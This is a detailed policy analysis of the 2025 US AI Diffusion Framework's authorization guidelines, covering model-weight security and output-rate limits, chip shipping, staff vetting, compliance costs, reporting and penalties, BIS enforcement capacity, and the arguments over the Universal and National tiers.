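Stricter rules applied to controlled model weights, the unpublished weights of the most heavily trained models. The company had to store them on devices that no other organization used. It also had to review every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights, determine the output rate each one needed to function, and enforce that rate as a limit.

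### The six-month extraction test

If the permitted output rate was high enough for someone to extract the weights in six months or less, the company could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined interface, such as one that accepts questions and returns answers. It also had to review and secure that interface against attempts to extract the model. The calculation is:

extraction time = size of the weights ÷ permitted output rate

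Suppose a model's weights take up 1 terabyte, and researchers can reach them through an interface limited to 50 kilobytes per second:

1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 50,000 bytes per second = 20,000,000 seconds

Extraction would take about 231 days, so the interface passes. The limit for a model of this size is about 63 kilobytes per second. At 100 kilobytes per second, extraction would take 116 days, and the company would have to slow the interface down or replace it with a narrow one.

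The result depends heavily on what counts as the size of the weights, which BIS did not define. Developers often store each weight as a 16-bit number, but models still work fairly well with 4 bits per weight, according to RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). A thief would then need to take only a quarter of the data. RAND advises developers to assume 4-bit weights and add a large margin, treating the weights as at least ten times smaller than they are in memory.

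| Permitted output rate | Full weights (1,000 GB) | 4-bit copy (250 GB) | One tenth of full size (100 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 KB per second | 116 days | 29 days | 12 days |
| 50 KB per second | 231 days | 58 days | 23 days |
| 5 KB per second | 6.3 years | 1.6 years | 231 days |

The 50-kilobyte interface passes only if the company counts the full weights.

The test also applied to each interface separately. Ten interfaces running at 50 kilobytes per second each would all pass, but someone using all ten could copy the full terabyte in 23 days.

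The rule would have left public chatbots largely unaffected because their users already reach them through a narrow interface, even though a busy chatbot sends out far more than 63 kilobytes of text per second in total. It would have had a greater effect on researchers who work directly with the weights. RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and studying their inner workings gives users full access to the weights. Under paragraph 15, a developer would have had to throttle or rebuild such tools.

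The 32 specialists RAND interviewed for its report disagreed about output limits. Some considered the limits an extremely useful defence that would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they would seriously harm that work without stopping thieves.

### Shipping and disposal

Paragraph 16 required a company to agree on a shipment security plan with its chip supplier. The plan had to include vetted carriers, a record of who held the chips at each stage, measures against theft and tampering, and an inspection and count on arrival.

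The authorized company was responsible for tracking the chips in transit, even if the supplier had hired the carrier. It had to report any theft, loss or tampering to BIS within 30 days, though a smuggler can fly chips to another country overnight. Paragraph 16 also required the company to report "anomalies", a wider term that might cover a broken seal or a late truck, but set no deadline for these.

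Paragraph 17 required verifiable procedures for wiping and disposing of old chips. The procedures had to ensure that discarded chips did not enable prohibited activities, including exceeding the caps on computing power. When a National holder resold a chip, it no longer counted towards the holder's cap, but the buyer could still use it. BIS did not require companies to destroy old chips, so they could sell them to eligible buyers if they kept good records.

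### Staff vetting and insider threats

Paragraph 18 required a plan for vetting everyone with access to the data center or its systems, and it set out specific checks for people who could enter without an escort.

| Person's background | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Named on a US Treasury sanctions list | The company had to check for this |
| Worked for a government, military or intelligence service in an embargoed destination | "Should be excluded from consideration" |
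| Worked for an organization on the Entity List or a sanctions list | "Should be excluded from consideration" |
| Worked for any other company based in an embargoed destination | Extra vetting of continuing ties and obligations |

The checks depended on a person's past employers, not on nationality. A Malaysian technician who had worked for Huawei would be excluded because Huawei is on the Entity List, while a Chinese citizen who had worked only for American companies would not fall into any of the four groups.

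The exclusion had no time limit and no exception for minor jobs. Read literally, it covered someone who had taught at a state school in China 20 years earlier. It might also have covered a Russian who had done compulsory military service, depending on whether that counts as employment.

The wording was also too narrow, because the specific checks applied only to people with unescorted access to the data center, which most naturally means the building. A system administrator who managed the servers remotely could do more damage than a cleaner with unescorted access, but came only under the general vetting plan, whose contents BIS left to the company.

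Companies also had to run a programme to detect and manage insider threats, following a CISA guide. RAND recommends the same guide and cites a Defense Department finding that in almost 40 percent of cases where employees were convicted of stealing data, other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Making it easy for staff to report concerns could therefore help companies catch some thieves earlier.

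### Cost and time

The best cost figures come from GAO, which asked 13 cloud providers what they had spent on FedRAMP authorizations between 2020 and 2022. Eight gave estimates, ranging from $300,000 to $3.7 million. One put the assessor's fee alone at about $367,000. A small business reported $3 million, including staff, contractors, the assessor and infrastructure changes.

These figures are only a rough guide to the cost of complying with paragraph 14. GAO did not separate the high level from the lower ones, and four of the eight providers left out their own labour costs. The figures also do not cover the additional building requirements, and a company with an authorization would have needed a new attestation every year.

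Even so, the cost would have been small for a large data center. At the price of $25,000 per H100 that Harithas used, 40,000 chips cost $1 billion, so $3.7 million would have added less than 0.4 percent. For a company with $50 million worth of chips, or 2,000 H100s, it would have added more than 7 percent.

Redesigning systems might have been harder than paying for the assessment. Eight providers told GAO that adapting services they had built for commercial customers was costly and slow. Some ran a separate environment for government customers and had to duplicate security functions there. Paragraph 14 applied to whole data centers, so a cloud company could not have confined the stricter controls to one part of its business.

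Estimates of how long an assessment takes are older. Federal News Network's *New report tries to bust FedRAMP myths about cost, usage* describes a review of about 500 projects by the assessment firm Coalfire, which found that FedRAMP authorization took about six months on average. That average included time spent waiting for government reviewers, which a company under paragraph 14 might have avoided. It also covered all levels, and the high level probably takes longer.

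A well-prepared cloud company could probably have met the January 2026 deadline if it had started when BIS published the rule. A company in an older building whose walls or doors did not meet the standards would have had more trouble, particularly if it rented the building and needed the landlord to do the work.

### Assessors and local law abroad

Paragraph 14 did not prevent assessors from working outside the United States, but they would have been hard to find. FedRAMP recognizes only a few dozen firms, and not all of them have assessed a service at the high level. These firms would have had to send staff to inspect sites in Johor or Nairobi every year, and some host governments might have objected to American inspectors in buildings that held their citizens' data.

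In Coalfire's *The Framework for AI Diffusion*, the firm offered to carry out the attestations and said it had assessed 114 products on FedRAMP's public list. But two providers had complained to GAO that assessors interpreted the same requirements differently, and one said this could raise costs significantly.

The staff checks could have caused legal problems, especially in Europe. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an employer needs a legal basis to process personal data. A legal obligation counts only if it comes from EU law or the law of a member state, so a German data center could not have used a US export rule as its basis. It would have needed another one, such as a legitimate interest in vetting that outweighed the interests of its staff.

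In Germany, works councils have a say in any technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, which could also complicate monitoring for insider threats. Rejecting applicants because they had worked for the Chinese government could lead to claims of indirect ethnic discrimination.

Vetting is still possible despite these problems. European banks already screen people against sanctions lists, and defence companies run stricter checks than paragraph 18 required. But those companies can often cite a national law that requires or permits the checks. BIS included no exception for conflicts with local law, so a company might have had to ask BIS for flexibility or its own government for legal authority to run the checks.

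### Comparison with RAND's security levels

RAND describes five security levels (SL) for protecting model weights, according to the attackers that a system could probably stop:

- SL1: amateurs;
- SL2: professional hackers looking for easy targets;
- SL3: criminal groups and insiders;
- SL4: most ordinary operations by leading state hackers;
- SL5: most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

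Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The Guidelines come closest to SL3, with some elements of SL4.

| RAND measure | RAND level | In the Guidelines? |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated devices for weights | SL3 | Yes, for controlled weights |
| Insider-threat programme | SL3 | Yes |
| Tests of physical security by mock intruders | SL3 | Yes |
| Numerical limits on how many people can reach the weights | SL3 | No |
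| Controls equivalent to FedRAMP High | SL4 | Yes |
| Limits on all output, enforced by hardware | SL4 | No, the company could use software |
| Chips that keep weights encrypted during use, where available | SL4 | Not by name |
| Storage on a completely isolated network, or in special tamper-proof hardware | SL5 | No |

The output limits differ most. At SL3, RAND suggests that researchers who can run any code on the weights should be able to extract less than 1 percent of them a year. At SL4, it suggests a limit of about 5 percent a year for all connections combined. An interface that just passed the six-month test could release the equivalent of the full weights twice a year, 40 times the SL4 figure. The test also did not limit the combined total.

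FedRAMP High alone would not have brought a data center to SL4. RAND lists it among many measures for that level, including a security team of about 100 people and four independent layers of defence. A data center that met the Guidelines would have been hard for criminals to breach, but probably not for a determined intelligence agency. This is a significant weakness because BIS's main concern was China.

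RAND did not intend its security levels as a formal standard. Some of the experts it consulted thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

### Security standards and practice in 2026

In August 2026, paragraph 14 still used FedRAMP's old terms, although FedRAMP had changed its system. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, the high level became "Class D", and the programme will accept no new certifications under its older method after 11 June 2027. The newer method, called 20x, left its pilot phase in June 2026 (FedRAMP, *Propelling Change*, 2026).

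Besides changing names, FedRAMP removed most of the specific values it had set within the NIST controls, and now expects providers to choose their own. Two data centers could follow the new rules and still differ in how often they carry out a particular check, so BIS could infer less from a requirement to be consistent with FedRAMP High than it could in January 2025.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary, providers used to have one hour to report any security incident and now have 15 minutes to report the more serious ones in a Class D system. But these reports concern federal customers' data and go to FedRAMP and the affected agencies. A data center in Kenya with no federal customers would have nothing to report, and paragraph 14 did not require it to notify BIS instead.

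AI developers' own practice is harder to judge because they publish few details. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker said that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. RAND rules this out at SL2 and above. Paragraph 15 would have barred any authorized company from keeping controlled weights on a laptop that held another organization's data or allowed unrestricted copying.

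Security specialists have turned to Security Level 5 (SL5), the highest level, which RAND considered out of reach in 2024. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, released in May 2026, is a first attempt to turn SL5 into requirements for AI data centers. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who co-wrote the 2024 RAND report, called for a national effort to reach SL5. Nevo also warned that AI models would increasingly help attackers with fewer resources. If so, a data center built to the 2025 Guidelines would become easier to break into over time, even if it passed its attestation every year.

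## Limits on use, reporting duties and penalties

BIS wrote the security standards to keep thieves and spies out of approved data centers. It used other parts of the Guidelines to restrict what approved companies and their customers could do with the chips and to check whether they complied.

### Where the chips could go

Section 748.15(d), as reproduced in AGORA, still required a company to keep its chips at its own authorized facilities. The company needed separate permission to pass them to anyone else, even a company in the same city.

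Paragraph 4 of the Guidelines named recipients who could not have the chips without authorization from BIS:

- companies and other entities based or located in embargoed destinations;
- anyone working for a party on the Entity List, the Treasury's main sanctions list or the State Department's nonproliferation sanctions lists;
- employees of government bodies of embargoed destinations;
- people who presented "a high risk of facilitating diversion" to those destinations.

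BIS did not explain how a company should recognize someone in the last group. An individual's nationality did not matter, so a Canadian consultant acting for Huawei was covered. Sales to recipients outside the list could still require authorization. For example, a company in Johor would have needed a licence or an exception, such as the one for small orders, to sell used chips to an Indonesian university.

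Paragraph 4 dealt with hardware, so it did not stop a cloud company from renting computing power to a Chinese customer. Paragraphs 7 and 9 set the limits on customers.

### Training the largest models

Paragraph 7 covered models with controlled weights, which are unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 operations, subject to exclusions. Without permission from BIS, an authorized company could not:

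- train such a model outside the listed destinations;
- rent out computing power anywhere for a company based outside the listed destinations to train one.

The ban extended to the company's parents and subsidiaries. It also applied to training "in whole or in part", so a developer could not do most of the training in Virginia and the rest in Johor.

| Who trains the model | Location of the chips | Allowed without permission? |
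|---|---|---|
| American authorization holder, for itself | Virginia | Yes |
| American authorization holder, for itself | Johor | No, because of the location |
| French customer of the American holder | Germany | Yes |
| French customer of the American holder | Johor | No, because of the location |
| Emirati customer of the American holder | Texas | No, because of the customer's headquarters |
| Malaysian holder of a National authorization for Germany, for itself | Germany | Apparently yes |

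The last case looks like an oversight. The Malaysian company would have been training in a listed destination and not renting computing power to anyone, but it would still have needed a licence to send the finished weights home, and its licence application would have faced a presumption of denial.

Paragraph 7 referred only to the customer's headquarters, so it did not cover an American subsidiary of an Emirati company. The Bureau of Industry and Security addressed such customers in its guidance on "red flags", the warning signs suppliers should look into before a deal. If a foreign-owned customer wanted to rent chips to train a controlled model, the cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model. If so, the cloud company had to apply for any necessary licence or tell the customer to do so. Otherwise it risked aiding a violation.

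A cloud company often cannot see what its customer is training, but it knows how many chip-hours it has sold. At its theoretical peak, an H100 performs about 3.56 × 10^18 16-bit operations an hour:

10^26 ÷ (3.56 × 10^18) = about 28 million chip-hours

A customer that bought fewer than about 28 million hours could not have reached the threshold with 16-bit training, even at peak speed. At 40 percent of peak speed, it would need about 70 million hours. With 8-bit operations, both figures would halve. Checking a customer's purchases against these figures fails if the customer divides the work between two cloud companies, since each sees only its own sales.

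Customers from any country could still train models below the threshold. For example, ByteDance could in principle have rented an American company's chips in Malaysia to train a model using 9 × 10^25 operations, as long as the work broke no other restriction.

### Running, adapting and storing models

The Guidelines left three activities open:

- offering access to a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive its answers;
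- renting out computing power for inference, which means running a finished model;
- fine-tuning a controlled model with up to 25 percent of the operations used in its original training.

BIS committed not to prohibit the first two unless it placed equivalent restrictions on computing in the United States. It wanted people around the world to use the most advanced models while the weights and the largest clusters stayed in safer places.

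The allowance for fine-tuning was large. For a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, it was 5 × 10^25 operations, which would take a cluster of 40,000 H100s about 37 days at 40 percent of peak speed. BIS did not say whether several rounds of fine-tuning counted together toward the limit.

Paragraph 8 narrowed these freedoms in practice, because a data center needs a copy of a model's weights to run or fine-tune it. An authorized company could store controlled weights in any listed destination. In the other destinations, it could store them only at a facility that:

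- had an owner or operator with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a listed destination; and
- met paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 on security and staff vetting by 15 January 2026.

A Malaysian company with a National authorization could therefore not keep controlled weights in a data center it owned and ran in Johor, even if the site was as secure as an American competitor's nearby. It could run published models and less heavily trained ones there. To offer customers a leading American model, it would have had to connect them to a data center that qualified.

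A closing clause in the Guidelines exempted the intentional publication of weights, data and code from every provision. A developer could therefore put a controlled model on the internet for anyone to download, even though it could not store the same model in an unapproved building in Nairobi.

### Military, intelligence and repressive uses

Under paragraph 9, a company was responsible for ensuring that nobody used items subject to US export rules to support:

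- activities restricted by Part 744 of the regulations, such as weapons programmes;
- military and intelligence organizations based or located in embargoed destinations;
- other military and intelligence organizations that BIS warned the company about;
- human rights abuses or the repression of democracy, including through censorship, unlawful surveillance and abusive collection of genetic data.

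The Bureau of Industry and Security made no exception for a company that did not know what its customer was doing. The duty also went beyond AI chips, because US export rules cover much ordinary hardware and software.

Paragraph 9 does not fit well with the ban on military ties in paragraph 2. The Emirati army could have rented computing power under paragraph 9 unless BIS had warned the company about it. But if the contract included joint research, the company might have lost its eligibility under paragraph 2.

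The human rights clause applied in every country, and BIS gave no test for what violated it. If a social network used rented chips to remove posts at its government's request, the cloud company would have had to decide whether that was censorship or lawful moderation.

### Two sets of reports

Authorized companies had to report to BIS four times a year, because § 748.15(f) and paragraph 10 of the Guidelines set separate schedules.

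| | Inventory report, § 748.15(f) | Chip count, paragraph 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Due | 15 January and 15 July | 1 February and 1 August |
| Chips covered | Those received under the authorization | All 3A090.a chips of the company, its parents and its subsidiaries, subject to the geographic wording |
| Main contents | Current inventory and dates of receipt | Quantities and types at each facility, total computing power, and chips lost, broken, moved or sold |
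| Customers | List of current customers, for National holders only | None |

BIS did not explain why it wanted both the inventory report and the chip count. Their deadlines were only 17 days apart, but the figures might not have matched, because the inventory report covered the half-year that had just ended, while BIS set no cut-off date for the chip count. A delivery in late January might have appeared in the chip count on 1 February but not in an inventory report until July.

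The January 2025 rule also required less reporting on use than the October 2024 rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security no longer required reports on how a data center was using its computing power or what each customer did with it. It still required a list of customers, but only from National holders.

The geographic wording of paragraph 10(a) is confusing. It required details of chips installed in destinations "except" Macau, Group D:5 and "countries not listed in paragraph (a)". Read literally, this covers only the listed countries, so a company had to give these details for Germany but not for Malaysia, where BIS had more reason to want them.

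BIS probably added the word "not" by mistake. Without it, the sentence would cover the other destinations, as similar phrases elsewhere in the Guidelines do. The opening of paragraph 10 also called for a "complete facility-specific chip accounting", and paragraph 10(b) called for a breakdown of total computing power everywhere outside the embargoed group. A cautious company would have reported every site. BIS would have needed figures for each country to check the Universal tier's 7 percent limit.

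### One company's calendar

Suppose BIS had enforced the rule and a Malaysian company held a National authorization for Malaysia throughout 2026. It receives 20,000 H100s on 20 January, and on 10 September it finds a server missing from a delivery.

| Date in 2026 | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 January | The cap rises to 120,000 H100-equivalents |
| 15 January | Inventory report and customer list for July to December 2025 are due; the main security and staff-vetting standards begin to apply |
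| 1 February | Chip count for the whole corporate group is due |
| 1 April | The cap rises to 170,000 |
| 1 July | The cap rises to 220,000 |
| 15 July | Inventory report and customer list for January to June are due, including the January delivery |
| 1 August | Second chip count is due |
| 1 October | The cap rises to 270,000 |
| 10 October | Last day to report the missing server |
| Once during the year | An outside assessor attests to the company's security |

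A Universal holder would have had to give notice of new sites, but not submit customer lists or meet quarterly caps. An American holder's compliance with the 50 percent limit would also have been tested on the two chip-count dates.

The 30-day deadline for reporting thefts and losses was in the paragraph on shipments. If a server disappeared from the data center, the company had to report the loss in its next chip count, which could be almost six months away. Paragraph 11 might have required the company to tell BIS sooner, but it set no deadline.

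### Records, inspections and self-reporting

Paragraph 11 required companies to monitor their own compliance, investigate the end users of their chips and keep all related records for five years. They also had to notify BIS if they failed to meet any requirement. BIS did not exempt minor lapses, so, read literally, the rule required a company to report itself if it fell behind on one of its roughly 400 security controls for a week.

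Companies had to let BIS audit their records and facilities. According to CustomsMobile, each application had to include a signed statement accepting on-site reviews by US officials. A host country could still have refused to admit the inspectors even though the company had consented, and the Guidelines did not say what BIS would do in that case.

### Penalties

Under paragraph 19, a company that broke the conditions could lose its status in one country or worldwide. BIS could also refuse it export licences or further chip allocations. A violation in Kenya by Company Y, the Mumbai firm in the earlier example, could therefore have also ended its authorization for Israel. BIS did not say in the Guidelines what would happen to chips that a company had already installed when it lost its status.

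Under paragraph 19, violators also remained subject to the ordinary penalties for export violations. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 sets the maximum civil penalty for each violation at $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. For an illegal transfer of 1,000 H100s at $25,000 each, the maximum civil penalty would be $50 million. Wilful violations can bring criminal fines of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

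Very large penalties are possible but rare. In its *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), BIS cited $1.19 billion in penalties against the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE and $300 million against Seagate, an American maker of hard drives. Its civil penalties for the previous fiscal year totaled just over $6.5 million. A large cloud company would probably have had more to fear from losing its status worldwide than from a fine.

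### What the reports could have caught

The reports were best suited to catching a company that bought too many chips. BIS could have used the inventory and dates of receipt to work out whether a National holder had exceeded its cap in any quarter. It could also have compared the company's figures with its suppliers' to look for unreported chips. Firms that reexported chips to authorized companies had to report the quantity and value twice a year, and exporters declared each shipment from the United States electronically.

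A company that lied about chips it had already received would have been harder to catch. Paragraph 10 required companies to report the quantities and types of chips, but not their serial numbers. A dishonest manager could have sold 500 chips to a smuggler and kept counting them in the company's reports, or listed them as broken. The *FY27 BIS PBR Funding Letter* (2026) from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supports more money for BIS, cites Justice Department cases involving billions of dollars' worth of AI chips smuggled into China, often through shell companies and intermediaries. Shell companies would have struggled to pass the vetting for an authorization, but they could have appeared on a customer list under harmless names because the rule did not require the list to show who owned each customer.

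BIS would also have learned little from the reports about how the chips were used. They did not cover training runs, so BIS could have learned of a breach of paragraph 7 only from the company, an informant or an inspection of its records.

Inspections could have made up for some of these weaknesses. Suppose 2 percent of the chips at a site are missing and an inspector checks 150 serial numbers at random against the purchase records. The chance of finding at least one missing chip is:

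1 − 0.98^150 = about 95 percent

If only 0.5 percent are missing, the chance falls to about 53 percent. At a site with 40,000 chips, that would be 200 chips.

Another option is to build location tracking into the chips. Dunlap, a former senior BIS agent, argued in Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement* (2025) that companies were not ready for this and that false alarms would waste investigators' time. Dunlap considered paperwork and end-use checks more realistic, provided BIS had more money.

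### Whether BIS had enough staff

In mid-2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had 12 export control officers overseas, which it called "far too few". They worked in ten cities, including Singapore, Dubai and New Delhi, but none in Africa or Latin America. BIS completed more than 1,440 end-use checks in 60 countries in a year, covering every kind of controlled good. Its field agents averaged 23 cases each, compared with 6 to 10 for FBI and Homeland Security agents doing similar work.

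Visiting the data centers would still have been feasible. BIS expected ten applications for the 2024 programme. If ten companies had won authorizations and each had ten foreign sites, visiting every site once a year would have added 100 checks, an increase of about 7 percent. These visits would have taken longer than an ordinary check, although outside assessors would already have reviewed the security controls. Investigating how customers used the chips would have required more time and technical knowledge.

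The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does not seem to have planned for much extra work. In the rule, it estimated that all the changes together would add 800 submissions, which it expected to fit within its existing paperwork estimates. It did not estimate how many staff it would need to check the reports. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) found that BIS had grown from 403 funded positions to 585 between fiscal years 2013 and 2024 without a long-term workforce plan. The Commerce Department agreed that BIS should have one, but told GAO in December 2025 that it planned no further response.

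*AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, a Bloomberg report carried by Transport Topics in April 2026, said that BIS had lost 101 employees, or 19 percent of its staff, since 2024. Export Administration, which writes BIS's rules and handles licences, had lost nearly a fifth of its staff. It includes the Office of Exporter Services, which would have received the inventory reports.

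Congress raised BIS's budget by 23 percent for fiscal 2026, but most of the new money was for enforcement jobs. For 2027, BIS requested another 290 enforcement agents and 40 more officers abroad, according to *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The officers could have inspected data centers, but the office that received the reports would still have needed people to read them and choose which sites to visit.

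## The case for the two tiers and the objections to them

Companies began arguing about the Universal and National authorizations before BIS had published them. Glueck (December 2024) predicted in *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* that the draft rule would give most of the world's advanced AI business to China. Later arguments were about four questions: whether the tiers favoured large American cloud companies, whether they damaged relations with partners left off the list, whether they would have reduced smuggling and remote Chinese use, and whether they would have pushed buyers to Chinese chips. BIS never enforced the rule, so the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is indirect.

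### What the two administrations argued

The Biden White House argued that AI in the wrong hands could help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. It also wanted to keep critical technology from moving offshore and ensure that "the world's AI runs on American rails". The Universal authorization would let trusted companies expand quickly while "keeping frontier training at home". The National authorization would let trusted foreign companies serve local, government and regional customers without letting chips reach China.

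Officials also had a practical reason for the two tiers. Winter-Levy (2025), in *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, traced them to a negotiation over G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. After the 2023 controls, G42 needed licences for Nvidia chips. It got access only after months of talks, in which it agreed to sell its stakes in Chinese firms, remove its Huawei equipment and work with Microsoft. The administration liked the result but thought the method too slow to repeat for every country and company, so the two authorizations turned similar demands into standard conditions.

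The rule had some support in both parties. Winter-Levy noted that the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party had urged the administration to go ahead, and that Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, had praised the approach in a newspaper article he wrote with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic. In February 2025, Harithas thought the Trump administration would more likely than not keep and expand the rule.

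The administration dropped it three months later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), a press release of 13 May, gave three reasons:

- the rule would have stifled American innovation;
- it would have burdened companies with new requirements;
- it would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

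Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, promised a "bold, inclusive strategy" of sharing American AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries. The release gave no figures for any of the three harms and did not discuss the authorizations separately from the rest of the rule. It also left out the argument American companies had pressed hardest, which was that buyers would turn to China.

The two sides disagreed about whether BIS had consulted industry. Glueck wrote that it had not, while the White House described ten months of engagement with companies, Congress and allies. BIS did not ask for public comments before it issued the rule, but according to Fortune (2025), Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle had all lobbied against it.

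### Did the tiers favour large American cloud companies?

Harithas argued that the rule would steer buyers in the other destinations towards American cloud companies and smaller providers from listed destinations. The buyers would then find it hard to leave, because switching to a supplier such as Huawei would require them to move their data, retrain their staff and rebuild their applications. Foreign operators would also be at a disadvantage, because the large cloud companies already had monitoring and compliance systems, while many foreign operators had built their networks with cheaper Chinese equipment and would have to replace it.

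Nvidia, whose customers included both groups, accused the administration of trying to "rig market outcomes and stifle competition".

Supporters largely accepted that the rule favored American firms. Winter-Levy wrote that officials wanted to use American cloud providers as gatekeepers. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), filed with BIS in April, described the limits as a way to ensure that the building of AI infrastructure "takes place in America and by American firms". Anthropic argued that chips and electrical equipment were too scarce for companies to build everywhere at once, and that some foreign governments were offering large sums and plentiful energy to attract data centers. It warned that without controls, the United States could depend on computing power abroad within three to five years. It compared this risk to the decline in the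 American share of world chip production, from 40 percent in 1990 to 12 percent.

Both sides had money at stake. Winter-Levy called some of the opposition from companies such as Nvidia and Oracle "self-serving", because the rule restricted their sales and building plans. Fortune reported that Nvidia earned more from chips sold abroad than in the United States. Anthropic needs large amounts of computing power, and if chips were as scarce as it said, fewer exports would have left more for American developers.

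The main reply to the charge of favouritism was the National authorization. Winter-Levy explained that officials wanted trusted local companies to act as gatekeepers too, and named G42 as one that could apply. The National tier also allowed more computing power in a single country than the Universal tier, except for companies with several million H100-equivalents.

That answers the objection for a medium-sized foreign company but not for the most ambitious ones. Harithas described plans by Reliance Industries, an Indian conglomerate, for a 3-gigawatt campus in Gujarat using Nvidia's Blackwell chips. As an Indian company, Reliance could have applied only for a National authorization, which in 2027 would have allowed about 84,400 GB300s. Nvidia puts 72 of these in a rack, and Harithas gives about 130 kilowatts as the power of the densest racks:

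84,400 ÷ 72 × 130 kW = about 152 megawatts

Even with cooling, the chips would use only about a twentieth of the campus's planned power. To fill much of the rest with advanced AI chips, Reliance would have needed tenants with their own authorizations, most likely American cloud companies.

American companies did not benefit equally either. Glueck complained of "enormous disparities among vendors", because a company with more chips at home could send more abroad. Patel and colleagues put both "Microsoft Regulatory Capture" and "Oracle Tears" in the title of their analysis for SemiAnalysis. The first phrase is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's lobbying against the rule. In *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, published in February 2025, Microsoft asked the new administration to abolish the quantitative caps. But it also asked the administration to keep the security standards,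 which a company of its size could afford much more easily than a small competitor could.

Glueck's more technical objection was that no data center abroad could meet those standards, because one control in the FedRAMP High baseline, SA-9(5), requires data centers to be in places under US jurisdiction. Under that strict reading, the Guidelines would have made both authorizations useless. BIS clearly did not intend this, since it wrote the standards for foreign sites and asked only for controls "consistent with" FedRAMP High. Still, BIS would have been wise to exempt companies from SA-9(5) explicitly.

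Later investment figures could not easily settle this dispute. Harithas, using SemiAnalysis data, found that nine of the 18 partners had more than 1 gigawatt of AI data center capacity planned, compared with four destinations outside that group. The partners were ahead before the rule could have had much effect, so their growth since then is not evidence that it favoured them. The direct test would have been to compare how quickly BIS approved Universal and National applicants and how often it refused each. The decision not to enforce the rule made that comparison impossible.

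The Center for a New American Security (2025), a Washington think tank, described the Trump administration's deals with Gulf countries as significant. The deals show that some foreign buyers could do well without the tiers. But these buyers were wealthy and had their governments' backing, so the deals are weak evidence of how a private company in Kenya or Malaysia would have fared under either system.

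### Did the list damage relations with partners?

The listed destinations included ten of the European Union's 27 members. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) named the 17 left out, including Poland, Austria, Portugal, Greece and the three Baltic states. Members of the Parliament argued that the rule split the EU's single market and endangered its common approach to AI.

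The European Commission objected on the day the White House announced the rule. In *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, it wrote that the EU should be able to buy American AI chips without limits and was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania warned of "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market", according to Turkel's *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls*, a commentary for the Hudson Institute think tank.

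The headquarters test illustrates their point. Suppose a German cloud company and a Polish one each want large data centers in Germany, Poland and Czechia.

| | German company | Polish company |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | AIA exception, with no limit on quantity | National authorization for Germany |
| Poland | Universal authorization | National authorization for Poland |
| Czechia | The same Universal authorization | National authorization for Czechia |
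| Arrangement between its own government and the United States | Not needed | Needed, on the stricter reading of the Guidelines |

EU law generally lets both companies do business across the Union on equal terms. Under the US rule, the German company would have needed one approval and the Polish company three. The Polish company could have applied for ordinary licences instead, but in Poland and Czechia these would have counted against the country allocations.

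The exclusions were also hard to explain. Of NATO's 32 members, 19 were not on the list. Glueck wrote that a leaked draft had named 20 partners, and that Switzerland and Poland disappeared from the list within about two weeks. Glueck also pointed out that the final rule put Israel in the same group as Yemen. Harithas inferred that the administration had applied a second, unofficial test of whether a country's own export controls and enforcement were close enough to the American ones. On that theory, officials saw some friendly countries in Eastern Europe and Southeast Asia as places from which chips might be diverted. This fits BIS's criterion about preventing diversion, but Poland could not know what it had to improve without seeing BIS's assessment.

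Defenders of the rule replied that the limits would affect few countries in practice. Winter-Levy wrote that the rule mainly affected the handful with both the ambition and the ability to build major AI data centers. The numbers for Europe support this. Leaving aside Cyprus, whose status was unclear, the 16 other excluded EU members had allocations totalling about 800,000 H100-equivalents, while RAND estimated about 123,000 for the whole of Europe at the start of 2026.

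Microsoft had just announced a $700 million expansion of its data centers in Poland when it asked why the country's leaders should accept second-tier status. The investment was less than 1 percent of the $80 billion that Microsoft planned to spend on AI infrastructure that year. Spending is only a rough guide to computing power, but the Polish project by itself was far below the 7 percent limit.

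European researchers feared that the controls could derail plans to train AI models on European supercomputers, according to Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025). The rule would not have stopped a Polish company from renting time on a machine in Finland, unless the company wanted to train an unpublished model above the threshold of 10^26 operations. Winter-Levy wrote in January 2025 that no existing model had reached that threshold. Buying chips for a new supercomputer in Poland would have been harder.

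Harithas thought this kind of reassurance missed the point, because telling a country that it was never going to win is quite different from telling it "you are not allowed to try". Microsoft made a similar argument on commercial grounds, saying that customers in the other destinations worried about whether they could buy enough computing power in future, even if they had enough now. A limit that is years away can still affect which supplier a customer builds around.

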